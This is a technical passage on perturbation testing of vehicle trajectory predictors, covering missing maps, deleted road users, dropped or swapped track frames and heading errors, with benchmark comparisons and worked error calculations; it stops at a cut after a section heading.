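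Training is the other source of random variation. A network starts from random weights and usually processes its training data in random order, so training it twice gives two somewhat different models. A bootstrap on one trained model can't measure this variation. Suppose three runs of the same predictor scored 1.30, 1.34 and 1.41 m. Their mean is 1.35 m, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 m. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is wide, roughly 1.21 to 1.49 m, so another predictor that scored 1.39 m in a single run could be better or worse.

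Training each model several times would take a lot of computing time. Konev and colleagues needed about three days on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor to train MotionCNN once. The 2023 benchmark needed four versions of it, one trained on clean data and one for each perturbation. Training each version five times would take about 60 days on the same hardware, and probably longer, because the perturbed training sets contain the original data and a changed copy. But even two or three runs of the clean model would have given readers an idea of how much its score varies.

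Random noise adds a further source of variation, which the fixed changes in the 2023 benchmark avoid. Salehi and colleagues add random errors to the input, so a second draw would give slightly different scores. Repeating the draw takes little compute because the model doesn't have to be retrained. For their first comparison, they used trained models that the developers had released, so each represents a single training run. Small differences in robustness between those models may therefore reflect chance variation in training as much as design.

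## Removing the road map or other road users

Most predictors receive a road map and the tracks of other road users in addition to the target's own track. A tester can delete either the map or the other users' tracks and leave the rest of the scene unchanged.

### Simulating a missing or wrong map

The way to remove the road map depends on the predictor's input format. For MotionCNN, the tester fills the three map channels of the input image with the value that represents empty ground in the training images and leaves the other 22 channels unchanged. That value isn't always zero. If the training images had a white background, a channel full of zeros would be solid black, which no real scene produces.

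MultiPath++ takes the map as numbers, so the tester can pass an empty list of road elements or flag every element as invalid. Overwriting the coordinates with zeros is riskier. The point (0, 0) is the target's own position in the agent-centred frame, so a network that doesn't check the flags would receive many lane points at that position. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *CausalAgents*, deleted road users by switching off their validity flags, and checked that each model ignored everything flagged this way. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues write only that they removed all road information, so readers have to check the published code to find out how.

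A map can also be present but wrong. Software in the car can easily detect that a map is missing and switch to a predictor trained without one, but a map that is two metres out of place arrives in the normal format, with nothing to mark it as wrong. If it puts the target in the oncoming lane, the prediction may well be worse than with no map. To simulate a misplaced map, the tester shifts and rotates all the map points before converting to the agent-centred frame and leaves the tracks unchanged.

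*D2HDMap* (2026) applies this kind of perturbation while training a system that draws a road map with the help of a stored one. It adds random shifts and rotations to the car's estimated position and direction. A shift moves every map point equally, but a rotation moves distant points more. An error of 2 degrees moves a lane point 5 m ahead by 17 cm and one 50 m ahead by 1.7 m. The same error is used when reading the stored map and when adding to it. A tester should likewise draw one error for the whole map, since a separate error for each line would move the lanes relative to one another.

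An outdated map is harder to simulate than a missing one because the tester has to remove a new lane or restore an old crossing while keeping the road layout plausible. The 2023 benchmark covers only the missing map.

### What the 2023 models lost

Removing the map raised the minADE of MotionCNN from 1.39 to 2.93 m (111%) and that of MultiPath++ from 1.34 to 2.30 m (72%). The constant-velocity model and the LSTM never use a map, so they stayed at 8.83 and 5.16 m. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the two larger models still outperform the simple ones without it.

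That is true by minADE, but the LSTM is again at a disadvantage because it predicts only one path. Under strong noise, DeMo++'s most confident path had about twice the error of its best one. If the same factor applied here, the most confident paths would be off by roughly 5.7 m for MotionCNN and 4.5 m for MultiPath++, compared with 5.16 m for the LSTM. On this rough estimate, a planner relying on a single path might gain little from the larger models without the map.

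Much of the added error seems to come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing map information. When MotionCNN's training included data without maps, its error on the same test data without maps was 1.59 m, so the missing information may account for only about 0.2 m of the original 1.54 m increase.

Some predictions also left the road. This error is understandable when the road is absent from the model's input, but the target's track and the positions of nearby cars often show where the lane goes. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues write that in their example scene, the history alone seems sufficient for a better prediction. They give no off-road rate for the whole test set.

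### Maps that the car draws while driving

Total loss of the map is more plausible for a car that draws its own map from camera images than for one that stores its map on board, because the drawn map fails when the cameras do. Kim and colleagues tested this on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They replaced the images from one, three or all six cameras with black ones and scored the resulting maps of a 60 by 30 m area around the car by mean average precision, out of 100.

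| Map builder | Input | All cameras working | Front camera lost | Three front cameras lost | All cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTracker | Cameras | 40.3 | 23.0 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| DAMap | Cameras and lidar | 39.4 | 35.8 | 34.2 | 29.2 |
| SatforHDMap | Cameras and satellite images | 27.0 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 14.3 |
| ReSMap, single frames | Cameras and satellite images | 47.3 | 44.2 | 42.6 | 40.1 |

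For a car with only cameras, the 2023 test of a completely missing map therefore realistically represents the failure of every camera. If the car also has lidar or satellite images, a partly wrong map is more realistic. ReSMap is Kim and colleagues' own system. A version that also stores earlier frames scored higher when the cameras worked (54.9) but lower when they all failed (32.9), because it stored the black images too.

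The damage depends on the dataset. Losing the front camera lowered MapTracker's score by 43% on nuScenes but only 10% on Argoverse 2. Clean scores also depend on how the data is split. The table uses a split with no overlap between training and test streets, where MapTracker scores 40.3 on nuScenes. On the standard nuScenes split, where the streets do overlap, it scores 76.1. Prediction tests on the standard split may therefore make live-built maps look better than they are, since the map builder has already trained on many of the same streets.

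To test the effect of errors in satellite images, Kim and colleagues shifted or rotated the image in a random fifth of the samples, with standard deviations of 1 m and 5 degrees. The score of the version with memory fell from 54.9 to 51.9. Because four fifths of the images were unchanged, the loss for an affected image is presumably several times larger than this overall drop.

Kim and colleagues scored the maps but did not run a predictor on them. In *Uncertainty Matters*, Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on prediction, but with working cameras. They trained a predictor called HiVT on maps from several map builders and compared the results with those from the dataset's true map.

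| Map given to HiVT | Map quality (mAP, 0 to 1) | minADE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 0.449 | 0.402 m | 9.8% |
| MapTRv2 | 0.554 | 0.406 m | 9.9% |
| MapTRv2 with lane centrelines | 0.479 | 0.379 m | 8.5% |
| The same, with uncertainty | 0.592 | 0.342 m | 5.6% |
| True map | – | 0.336 m | 5.4% |

With the MapTR map, minADE was 20% higher than with the true map, and the miss rate was 83% higher. It seems that most predictions barely changed, while a few more went badly wrong. The errors are much smaller than in the 2023 benchmark, but the two tests measure different things. The 2023 benchmark removed the map from models that had always had a perfect one. HiVT had trained on the imperfect maps and could adapt to their faults, and most of each map was presumably usable.

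A better map score doesn't guarantee better predictions. MapTRv2 scores well above MapTR, yet HiVT's predictions were very slightly worse with its maps. Adding lane centrelines helped more, probably because cars drive along them. The centreline version has an extra type of line to get right, so its map score isn't strictly comparable. A team choosing a map builder for a predictor should test the two together.

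In the row "with uncertainty", the map builder also estimates how far each point may be from its true position and how the errors of neighbouring points are correlated. If one point on a kerb is half a metre too far left, the next one usually is too. With this information, the predictor can learn to rely less on the uncertain parts of the map, and its error came within 2% of the error with the true map. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) adds semantic uncertainty, which presumably means uncertainty about what kind of map element a line is.

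Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*, studied when information about map uncertainty helps a predictor. For each scene they compared how far the car had turned in the past two seconds with how far it would turn in the next two. In 52% of scenes the two were almost equal, because the car was driving straight or following a steady curve. In those scenes, an earlier method of adding map uncertainty slightly increased the prediction error, from 0.347 m to 0.349 m. The method helped when the car was about to change its motion, for instance from driving straight to turning. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the predictor both with and without the uncertainty and use a small network to weight the two results. The version without uncertainty got an average weight of 0.82 in steady driving and 0.37 otherwise.

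The same split would be useful in a missing-map test. A car that continues its recent motion is fairly predictable from its history alone, so an average dominated by such cars could hide a large drop in accuracy at junctions.

*Using Language and Road Manuals to Inform Map Reconstruction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments another predictor, DenseTNT, was about as accurate with maps from the map builder StreamMapNet as with the true map, and more accurate with maps from the centreline version of MapTRv2. But individual map errors can be serious. In one scene in *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (2024), StreamMapNet drew a road boundary across the middle of the road, and the predictions went wrong. A useful next experiment would be to black out the front camera and give the predictor the map that the map builder then produces.

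### Deleting road users that don't matter

Other road users are harder to remove than the map, because some of them influenced the target's path. To identify influential road users, Roelofs and colleagues (2022) had five people watch each 20-second segment of the Waymo validation data and mark every road user that influenced the driving of the recording car, including doubtful cases. Roelofs and colleagues call a road user causal if at least one of the five people marked it.

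On average, only 13% of the road users in a scene were causal, and these were 28 m away, compared with 49 m for all road users. Cyclists were more likely to be causal than cars or pedestrians, perhaps because many cars are parked and many pedestrians are on the pavement. The five labellers sometimes disagreed, and 24% of the causal road users were marked by only one of them.

Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the non-causal road users and predicted the recording car's path again. If the labels are right, the deletion wouldn't have changed the car's true path, so the prediction shouldn't change either.

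| Model | minADE, full scene | minADE, non-causal deleted | Change in average | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | +5% | 0.141 m (37.5%) |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | +6% | 0.067 m (26.8%) |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | +3% | 0.101 m (25.7%) |

The abstract gives a relative change of 25–38%, which is easy to misread as a loss of accuracy. It is the mean absolute change:

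mean absolute change = average over scenes of | perturbed minADE − original minADE |

If the error grows by 0.2 m in one scene and shrinks by 0.2 m in another, the average error stays the same, but the mean absolute change is 0.2 m. In the full set of models, including those trained to predict all road users, average minADE rose by 2–8%, so accuracy hardly suffered overall. But the large mean absolute change means that the predictions depended on things that should have made no difference. The error changed little in most scenes, but in some it changed by more than 1 m, and occasionally by up to 8 m.

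The models responded more to the deletion of causal road users than to the deletion of the same number of non-causal ones. Averaged over the models, the mean absolute change was 0.145 m when Roelofs and colleagues deleted the causal road users and 0.051 m when they deleted an equal number of non-causal ones. Deleting all the non-causal road users, who are far more numerous, gave 0.131 m, and deleting everything stationary, such as parked cars, gave 0.089 m.

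Part of the effect probably comes from how empty the altered scenes are. Roelofs and colleagues suggest this as one explanation, because removing 87% of the road users leaves a street unlike most of the training data. Another is overfitting, since models that had overfitted their training data were more sensitive. Roelofs and colleagues also plotted scenes in which the predictions broke the rules of the road once the irrelevant cars were gone, even though the map remained. The models may have used rows of cars to infer where the road was. That would also help to explain why MotionCNN and MultiPath++ remained usable without a map in 2023, because the other cars were still in the scene.

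The labels can omit road users that influence the recording car indirectly. In a queue of five cars, for example, labellers only had to mark the one directly ahead, although the first car's braking would eventually affect everyone behind it. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) criticises the benchmark for this omission, and for deleting road users as a group when labellers had judged them one at a time. Without the rest of the queue, it may be reasonable to predict that the car ahead will soon move off, so some of the measured sensitivity could be justified. The test also covers only the recording car, whose path an automated vehicle doesn't need to predict from outside.

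### Later work on irrelevant road users

In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) reused the labels in a harsher test. They held back the 15% of scenes with the most non-causal road users, trained on the rest, and deleted the non-causal road users from the held-back scenes. The minADE of four models was 23–35% higher there than on ordinary validation scenes. Unlike the 2022 test, this one compares different scenes, and crowded scenes may be harder even without the deletion. A simple model that uses neither the map nor the other road users also did worse, by 6%, though the deletion can't have affected it. Each model was trained only once per benchmark, so some of the differences between models may be chance.

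One response has been to build predictors that filter out irrelevant road users. The model in *Curb Your Attention* (2024) uses a separate network to estimate which road users influence a given one, and a gate to suppress information from the rest.

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) used Shapley values to estimate the effect of each neighbour separately. A neighbour's Shapley value is the average change in the model's error when that neighbour is added to the scene, across the possible combinations of the others. A few neighbours improved the predictions, and many made them worse. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the models did only slightly better with all the neighbours than with none.

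Using only the helpful neighbours gave the best results, but a car couldn't do this, because Jost and colleagues identified them by comparing the predictions with the true path. Selecting neighbours this way would reduce the error even if each one only nudged the prediction in a random direction, because about half of the nudges would happen to go towards the true path. The harmful neighbours had a much stronger effect on new scenes than on the training scenes, which is better evidence of a real problem. Jost and colleagues take this difference as a hint of overfitting.

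### Predictions that improve with less input

The many predictions that improved without the map in the 2023 benchmark raise the same difficulty. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the models had learned wrong relationships, but luck could also be responsible. Roelofs and colleagues had found something similar with MultiPath++, where deleting road users improved a large share of the predictions:

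| Road users deleted | Predictions that improved |
|---|---|
| Causal | 42.7% |
| Non-causal | 43.0% |
| Non-causal, as many as there are causal | 49.6% |
| Stationary | 51.0% |

A perturbation that is as likely to move a prediction towards the true path as away from it will improve about half of the predictions, so these shares are less surprising than they seem. The two mildest deletions improve almost exactly half.

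A perturbation that raises the average error can still improve many predictions. Suppose that removing the map improves 45 of 100 predictions by 0.2 m, worsens another 45 by 0.2 m, and worsens the last ten by 9.6 m. The average error rises by 0.96 m, the same as for MultiPath++ in 2023. After Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues trained the models partly without maps, the share of predictions that improved when the map was removed grew, reaching half for MotionCNN. They treat this growth as further evidence, but chance would also produce a share of about half in a model that had largely stopped depending on the map.

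Retraining the model from different random starts helps to show whether predictions improve without the map because of luck in training, and five such runs on clean data give a clearer answer than two. The tester removes the map and counts, for each target, how many of the five models predict better. If 43% of predictions improve in each model and it's pure luck which ones, about 1.5% of targets (0.43⁵) should improve in all five. If 20% do, luck in training can't explain the result. Comparing the five models with one another on clean data also helps, because switching from one to another will improve many predictions too. Improvements from removing the map deserve attention only if they are larger or more consistent than those from switching models.

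Nobody seems to have published this comparison for the 2023 models, but Jost and colleagues ran a similar one for neighbouring road users. They trained each model five times on nuScenes and part of the Waymo data, then calculated how often the copies agreed that a given neighbour was helpful. As a control, they ran a single trained model with different random seeds. They report that models' use of neighbours varies significantly between training runs. This suggests that many of the individual gains and losses are accidents of training, at least for road users. That is still a concern, because a model whose use of other traffic depends on its random start hasn't reliably learned which traffic matters.

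An improvement that appears in all five models still doesn't prove that they learned something wrong. Suppose 90% of the cars passing a certain kind of driveway go straight and 10% turn in, and the map leads the models to put all their candidate trajectories along the road. Without the map, the candidates spread out and one happens to cover the driveway. All five models will then do better without the map for the cars that turned in, although using the map was right for the other 90%. The tester can check for this by choosing a type of scene in advance, such as all cars passing a driveway, and averaging the error over every car in it. If the average error still falls when the map is removed, the models are using the map badly in such places.

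## Late detections, dropped frames and broken tracks

Removing the map or the neighbours leaves the target's own track intact, but perception faults can damage that too. When the cyclist comes out from behind the van, her track starts with a single observation. If the detector misses her in a few frames, the track has gaps. If the tracker confuses her with another cyclist, her track contains part of the other cyclist's path.

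### Four ways to damage a history

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s and a sensor observes it ten times a second. A second car in the next lane drives at 5 m/s and starts 8 m ahead. The table shows the first car's forward position, in metres, over six frames.

| Fault | Positions received | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | None |
| Only the last observation kept | –, –, –, –, –, 5 | Past path, acceleration and turning, and also speed unless the data contain it as a separate number |
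| Frames dropped at random | 0, –, –, 3, –, 5 | Details of recent braking or turning |
| Every second frame dropped | –, 1, –, 3, –, 5 | Only very quick changes |
| Identities swapped after the third frame | 8, 8.5, 9, 3, 4, 5 | The true early path, replaced by the other car's |

To simulate a late detection, the tester marks every state except the newest as invalid. The main choice is whether to keep the velocity stored with that state, as the 2023 benchmark did, or delete it for a stricter test.

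Song, Luan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning*, give a usable method for simulating random drops. They drop each observation with a set probability of up to 60%, but always keep the newest so that the predictor has a current position for the target. They fill each gap with the nearest remaining position and add a flag that marks it as filled in.

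Random dropping is a poor substitute for a late-detection test because it almost never leaves only the latest observation. Argoverse 1 tracks have 20 observations, and even at a drop rate of 60%, the chance of losing all 19 before the latest is about 1 in 16,000. At Konev's rate of 15%, a Waymo history would lose all ten earlier observations about six times in a billion. So even if the 2023 version of MultiPath++ trained with Konev's random gaps, it practically never had to predict from a single observation.

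Random drops best represent a detector that occasionally misses individual objects. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, moved recorded lidar points by no more than 2 cm, about the accuracy of the sensor. This changed the number of obstacles detected by up to 17.5% for PointRCNN and up to 3.1% for TED, a newer detector. The recorded frames were not consecutive, so we can't tell from the results whether a detector misses the same object several times in a row. An object behind a van disappears for many consecutive frames, and independent random drops rarely produce such a gap.

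Regular gaps are more typical of an overloaded computer. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) replayed lidar scans to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, at 20 scans a second, twice Apollo's default rate. Apollo's lidar detector took 116 ms per scan on average. Apollo dropped 52.7% of the scans because it always continues with the newest one and discards the others that arrived in the meantime.

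A tester can imitate such an overload by deleting every second frame for all road users at once. The remaining observations must keep their original times. If the tester instead spaces them a tenth of a second apart, the car in the example appears to move 2 m per step, which is 20 m/s instead of 10 m/s.

To swap two identities, the tester exchanges the two tracks' observations from before a chosen moment and leaves the later observations and the true futures unchanged. The most realistic pairs are road users of the same type that pass close to each other. In the example, the car seems to jump 6 m backwards in a tenth of a second. Unlike a gap, a swap leaves no invalid flags, so nothing in the predictor's input marks the wrong positions. They also stay in the input until they are older than the history window.

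### A single observation

The 2023 benchmark tested the most extreme of these gaps, with only the newest observation left.

| Model | minADE, full history | minADE, one observation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 m | 8.83 m | 0 m |
| LSTM | 5.16 m | 9.44 m | 4.28 m (83%) |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 m | 3.96 m | 2.57 m (185%) |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 m | 2.49 m | 1.15 m (86%) |

The LSTM's error grew the most in metres and ended up higher than that of constant velocity. MotionCNN's error grew the most relative to its clean error, which Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues attribute to its images not including speeds. In a single frame, a car at 5 m/s looks the same as a car at 15 m/s, although the faster car would travel 80 m further in eight seconds at constant speed. MultiPath++ receives the current speed as a number, so it still has this information when the history is cut to one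 frame.

The missing speed probably explains only part of MotionCNN's increase in error. After the network was retrained on single observations, its error under the same fault was 1.75 m, although the images still contained no speed. Most of the original increase therefore seems to come from ten empty image channels that the network had not learned to handle. The retrained network may compensate for the missing speed by spreading its candidate trajectories over several speeds, or by estimating speed from the surrounding traffic.

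The LSTM's result is harder to explain. The network's last observation contains the same position and velocity that the constant-velocity model uses, so in principle it could have matched that model's 8.83 m. Retraining barely helped (9.37 m), so unfamiliar input can't be the main cause. Perhaps the network had learned to rely on the sequence of positions and made little use of the velocity.

The constant-velocity baseline also has an unfair advantage in this test, because it keeps a velocity that a car with a single lidar detection would not have. Without that velocity, it would have to predict that the cyclist stays still. Deleting the velocity for all four models would make the comparison fairer and probably increase the errors of MultiPath++ and the LSTM too.

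In one example scene, MultiPath++ predicted paths that left the road, even though it still had the complete map. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the model had not learned that vehicles normally stay on the road.

### Gaps in a longer track

The damage from gaps in a track depends on how a predictor uses the remaining history. Song and colleagues compared their predictor, PRIME, with LaneGCN and a simple baseline after retraining all three on tracks with random gaps. As the drop rate rose, PRIME's miss rate increased by only 3.6% of its original value, while the other two predictors' miss rates increased by around 30–40%.

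Unlike the other two, PRIME first uses a motion planner to generate paths that the target could physically drive from its current state along the lanes on the map, then ranks them with a neural network. A damaged history can spoil the ranking, but the paths remain drivable. On the clean test data, PRIME also had a lower miss rate than LaneGCN (11.5% against 16.3%) but a worse minADE (1.22 m against 0.87 m).

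PRIME would probably not cope as well with late detections. Argoverse 1 contains positions but no velocities, so PRIME has to estimate the target's current speed from earlier positions. Gaps make this estimate less precise, and PRIME cannot make it at all from a single observation.

### Two tests of Trajectron++ that seem to disagree

Two studies tested the predictor Trajectron++ on nuScenes data with missing frames and reached apparently opposite conclusions. In 2024, Pham and colleagues found that removing a single frame moved predictions by more than a metre on average. *ADPerf*, which shares two authors with that study, found that Trajectron++ coped well even when many frames were missing.

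| | Pham and colleagues, 2024 | Pham and colleagues, 2025 (*ADPerf*) |
|---|---|---|
| Frames removed | One | Those that an overloaded detector would drop, at most two in a row |
| Replacement | The previous position | The previous frame's values |
| Compared with | The prediction from the intact history | The prediction with no frames dropped |
| Road users counted | All in 150 scenes | Moving ones only |
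| Average deviation | 1.82 m in one direction, 0.97 m in the other | Increases of up to 0.24 m |

Both studies measured how much the prediction changed, not how far it was from the true path, so the choice of metric doesn't explain their disagreement. It does limit what either result means, because a prediction that moves by 1.82 m may have moved closer to the true path. The choice of road users doesn't explain the disagreement either. *ADPerf* counted only moving ones, while the 2024 average included parked cars, which should have made it smaller because repeating a parked car's position changes almost nothing.

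Both studies filled the missing frame with old values instead of leaving a gap, and neither describes a flag like the one in the recipe from Song and colleagues. Trajectron++ therefore received a track in which the car stopped for one frame and then jumped forward. Repeating the previous position has the same effect as shifting the current one back by the distance the car travelled in one frame.

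This distance depends on the frame rate. A car driving at 10 m/s covers 1 m between frames at ten frames a second and 5 m at two. Both papers mention rates of ten frames a second or more for trajectory prediction, but the standard nuScenes prediction data have only two positions a second.

Another test from 2024 makes the lower rate more likely. Pham and colleagues shifted the positions by fixed amounts, either in every frame or in every third frame. On average, the predictions moved by about as much as the positions. Among the most affected 1%, shifting every third frame usually had more effect than shifting every frame, presumably because a shift that comes and goes looks like movement. In one case, a shift of 8 cm along one axis in every frame moved the prediction by 8 cm along that axis, while the same shift in every third frame moved it by 17 cm on average.

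If repeating one position moved the average prediction by around 2 m, the road users must have travelled a metre or more between frames. Nearly half of the road users in the 2024 test were pedestrians, who walk about 0.14 m in a tenth of a second and 0.7 m in half a second. Such a large average deviation would therefore be hard to explain at ten frames a second. If the test used two frames a second, its "single frame" was half a second of missing movement.

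The 0.24 m in *ADPerf* appears to be an increase over the deviation that Trajectron++ already showed when the detector processed unaltered scans and dropped some of them for lack of time. The researchers added noise or extra obstacles to slow the detector further, but for PointPillar, the detector behind this figure, noise raised the drop rate by at most 3.75%. The total deviation from all dropped frames must therefore be larger than 0.24 m, although Pham and colleagues describe it as small too. They suggest that the dropped frames had little effect on Trajectron++ because it never lost more than two in a row and, at ten frames a second, still had plenty of recent positions.

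Which frame goes missing probably matters too. If the newest position is out of date, every predicted path starts from the wrong place, while an error half a second earlier may have little effect. The 2024 paper doesn't identify the replaced frame. A clearer test would give each gap's length in seconds and how long before the prediction it ended, and measure the error against the true path.

### When missing frames break the track

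A simulated drive in *ADPerf* shows that frame drops can do far more damage than the Trajectron++ figures suggest. A car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, had to drive 60 m and change lanes, which normally took 30 seconds. Pham and colleagues then added four vehicles to the neighbouring lane, which gave the lidar detector more to process. The share of scans that took longer than 100 ms rose from 13.8% to 23%, and the car stopped and never changed lanes, although it could have done so safely.

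They traced the failure to the tracker, which deletes the track of any road user that goes undetected for more than a second and starts a new one if the road user reappears. The predictor then has no history for a car that has been nearby the whole time. The predictor's poor forecasts soon disagreed with the car's actual position, so the planner kept recalculating its route and the automated car froze.

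This result comes from one scenario in one simulator, but the mechanism seems general. The Trajectron++ test could not have triggered it, because it never removed more than two frames in a row and always kept each road user's identity. A tester can include this effect by applying the tracker's own rule and, when a gap exceeds the tracker's limit, removing the road user's earlier history as well.

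### Predicting without stable tracks

After such a restart, the car still has the earlier detections in memory, but they are not linked to the new track. *HiMAP* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictor that uses these detections without needing to match each one to a road user.

For each past frame, HiMAP records which parts of each lane had road users on or near them. Starting from the target's current position, speed and heading, it then works backwards through these records, estimating where the target was at each step. For example, if a car is now 30 m into a lane and driving at 10 m/s, a detection at 29 m a tenth of a second ago is a good match. On average, the reconstructed positions were 0.12 m from the true ones. HiMAP then predicts six candidate trajectories from the reconstructed path, the current state and the map.

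Xu and colleagues tested HiMAP on Argoverse 2 with all identities removed. They compared it with QCNet, which it builds on, and with DeMo, the predecessor of DeMo++.

| Predictor | Identities available | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeMo | Yes | 0.61 m | 1.17 m | 13% |
| QCNet | Yes | 0.65 m | 1.29 m | 16% |
| DeMo | No | 2.09 m | 3.16 m | 47% |
| QCNet | No | 2.00 m | 3.23 m | 52% |
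| QCNet, partly retrained | No | 0.77 m | 1.49 m | 21% |
| HiMAP | No | 0.68 m | 1.33 m | 17% |

Without identities, QCNet can use only the target's current state, so removing them is close to a late-detection test. QCNet's error tripled, while MultiPath++'s error grew by a factor of 1.9 in 2023. This may be partly because QCNet lost five seconds of history and MultiPath++ lost only one.

HiMAP comes close to the accuracy QCNet achieves with perfect tracks, but most of the recovery doesn't require HiMAP's new design. Retraining only QCNet's decoder, the part that produces the trajectories, reduced the error from 2.00 to 0.77 m, and HiMAP's error was 0.09 m lower still. HiMAP's miss rate was 4 percentage points below the retrained QCNet's 21%. The paper's abstract calls this a 4% reduction, but the relative reduction is nearly a fifth.

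Xu and colleagues also measured how long QCNet needs to recover after a track restarts. QCNet had a lower minADE than HiMAP after 13 tracked frames and a lower minFDE after 14, or about 1.3 to 1.4 seconds. Vehicles in the dataset travelled 10.7 m on average in that time, and fast ones more than 30 m. A car could therefore use HiMAP for road users with short tracks and a conventional predictor for the rest.

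The test was limited because its detections came from the clean dataset, with accurate positions and velocities, and lacked only identities. HiMAP also needs earlier detections to recover a history. It could help if the tracker loses the cyclist and gives her a new identity, but not when she first appears from behind the van, because no earlier frame contains her.

### How much history a predictor needs

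Another approach is to build a predictor that needs only a short track to start. *SHARP* (Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) processes the history in windows of about one second and carries a summary of the scene from each window to the next. For each road user in the new window, the network gives extra weight to the earlier summary with the same identity, but it can also use the summaries of other road users nearby.

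Short windows should limit the damage when two cars' identities are swapped. Only the window in which the swap happens contains a jump, and later windows contain consistent tracks. The summary carried over would belong to the wrong car, but the network could still pick out the right one by its position. Prutsch and colleagues argue that short windows make recovery from broken tracks possible, but the experiments in the main paper vary only the length of the history. Further robustness tests are in a supplement.

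These experiments allow a direct comparison with three other predictors. RealMotion and DeMo also carry information from one window to the next, but their windows are three seconds long. POP learns to reconstruct the missing part of a short history. All results below are minADE over the same six-second future in Argoverse 2.

| History | RealMotion | DeMo | POP | SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | – | – | 2.24 m | 0.76 m |
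| 3 s | 0.79 m | 0.79 m | 0.92 m | 0.73 m |
| 4 s | 0.71 m | 0.68 m | – | 0.67 m |
| 5 s | 0.67 m | 0.61 m | 0.79 m | 0.64 m |

DeMo is the most accurate with the full five seconds of history, but SHARP loses less accuracy as the history gets shorter. With one second, its error is only 19% higher than with five. Most of this robustness comes from training, which reduces the error of two predictions for each window, one made with the earlier summary and one without it. When Prutsch and colleagues left out the prediction without the summary, the error with one second of history rose from 0.76 m to 1.11 m. Including that prediction increased the error with the full history by only 0.01 m.

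Testers should compare histories of different lengths at the same moment in each recording. With three seconds of history, DeMo's error was 0.62 m when it predicted from the fourth second and 0.79 m from the fifth. SHARP's error rose from 0.63 to 0.73 m, so the later moment seems harder to predict from, regardless of the history. A tester who shortens the history by predicting earlier would measure the effect of the shorter history together with the effect of the earlier moment.

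SHARP is also faster than the other two streaming predictors. For 64 road users, it took 57 ms on one graphics processor, compared with 88 ms for DeMo and 140 ms for RealMotion. When new data arrive every 100 ms, a predictor that takes 140 ms would have to skip some frames.

The results from *HiMAP* also suggest that the most recent second of history is the most valuable. The minADE on the validation data was 0.78 m with one second of reconstructed history, 0.76 m with three seconds, and 0.77 m with five. Xu and colleagues suggest that longer reconstructions add noise, partly because many road users in the dataset have fewer than 30 past observations.

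In the main paper's tests, SHARP always received at least two observed positions. In the shortest test, on nuScenes, the two positions were half a second apart, and SHARP's error was 1.18 m, compared with 1.13 m for four positions. Two positions are enough to calculate a speed, which MotionCNN lacked in the 2023 test.

At ten frames a second, a predictor has only one observation of a newly detected cyclist for the first tenth of a second. The second observation allows a rough estimate of speed. If each position has a random error of 0.1 m, the speed error is about 1.4 m/s, which is large for someone cycling at 4 m/s. The estimate improves with every further frame. Testing the 2023 models with one, two, three, five and ten observations would show how quickly their predictions recover, and so how far the car drives before it can rely on them.

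## Errors in heading and position

A complete track can still contain errors. The detector may find the cyclist in every frame but give her box the wrong heading, or another vehicle may report her position two metres off. Nothing in the predictor's input marks these values as faulty.

### How a wrong heading rotates the scene

The conversion to the agent-centred frame applies the target's last heading to every point in the scene. Let δ be the error in that heading, counted anticlockwise. Replacing θ by θ + δ in the two conversion formulas and expanding the sines and cosines gives the coordinates that the predictor receives:

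wrong forward = forward·cos δ + left·sin δ
wrong left = left·cos δ − forward·sin δ

This rotates all lane points, neighbours and past positions clockwise by δ about the target's last position, so their distances from that position do not change.

If a car is driving at 10 m/s along a straight lane, its position one second ago was (−10, 0), ten metres behind its present position. A heading error of 90 degrees moves this point to (0, 10), ten metres to the left, and makes the lane ahead run to the right. The predictor's input then shows a car that has moved sideways along a lane perpendicular to its heading.

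Suppose the predictor simply continues forward at 10 m/s. The vehicle converts this path back to map coordinates with the same wrong heading, so the path leaves the car's last position at an angle δ to the true one. After t seconds, the true and the predicted positions are both v·t away from the last position. The three points form a triangle with two equal sides, and cutting it in half gives two right-angled triangles with hypotenuse v·t and angle δ/2. The distance between the two positions is therefore

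error at time t = 2·v·t·sin(δ/2)

The average displacement error is the mean of the position error over all time steps. For 80 positions at ten per second, the mean of t is (0.1 + 8.0)/2 = 4.05 s, so the average error at 10 m/s is 2 · 10 · 4.05 · sin(δ/2) = 81·sin(δ/2) metres.

| Heading error | Average error over 8 s at 10 m/s |
|---|---|
| 1° | 0.7 m |
| 5° | 3.5 m |
| 10° | 7.1 m |
| 45° | 31.0 m |
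| 90° | 57.3 m |
| 180° | 81.0 m |

For small angles, the error grows by about 0.7 m per degree, roughly half of MultiPath++'s clean error of 1.34 m. Above 60 degrees, predicting that the car stays where it is would be more accurate than predicting that it moves in the wrong direction.

The formula also works for curved paths if v·t is replaced by the straight-line distance from the last position to the true future position. A parked car therefore has no error, however wrong its heading is, and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s has an average error of 8 m when the heading is off by 90 degrees.

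### What the history and the map could correct

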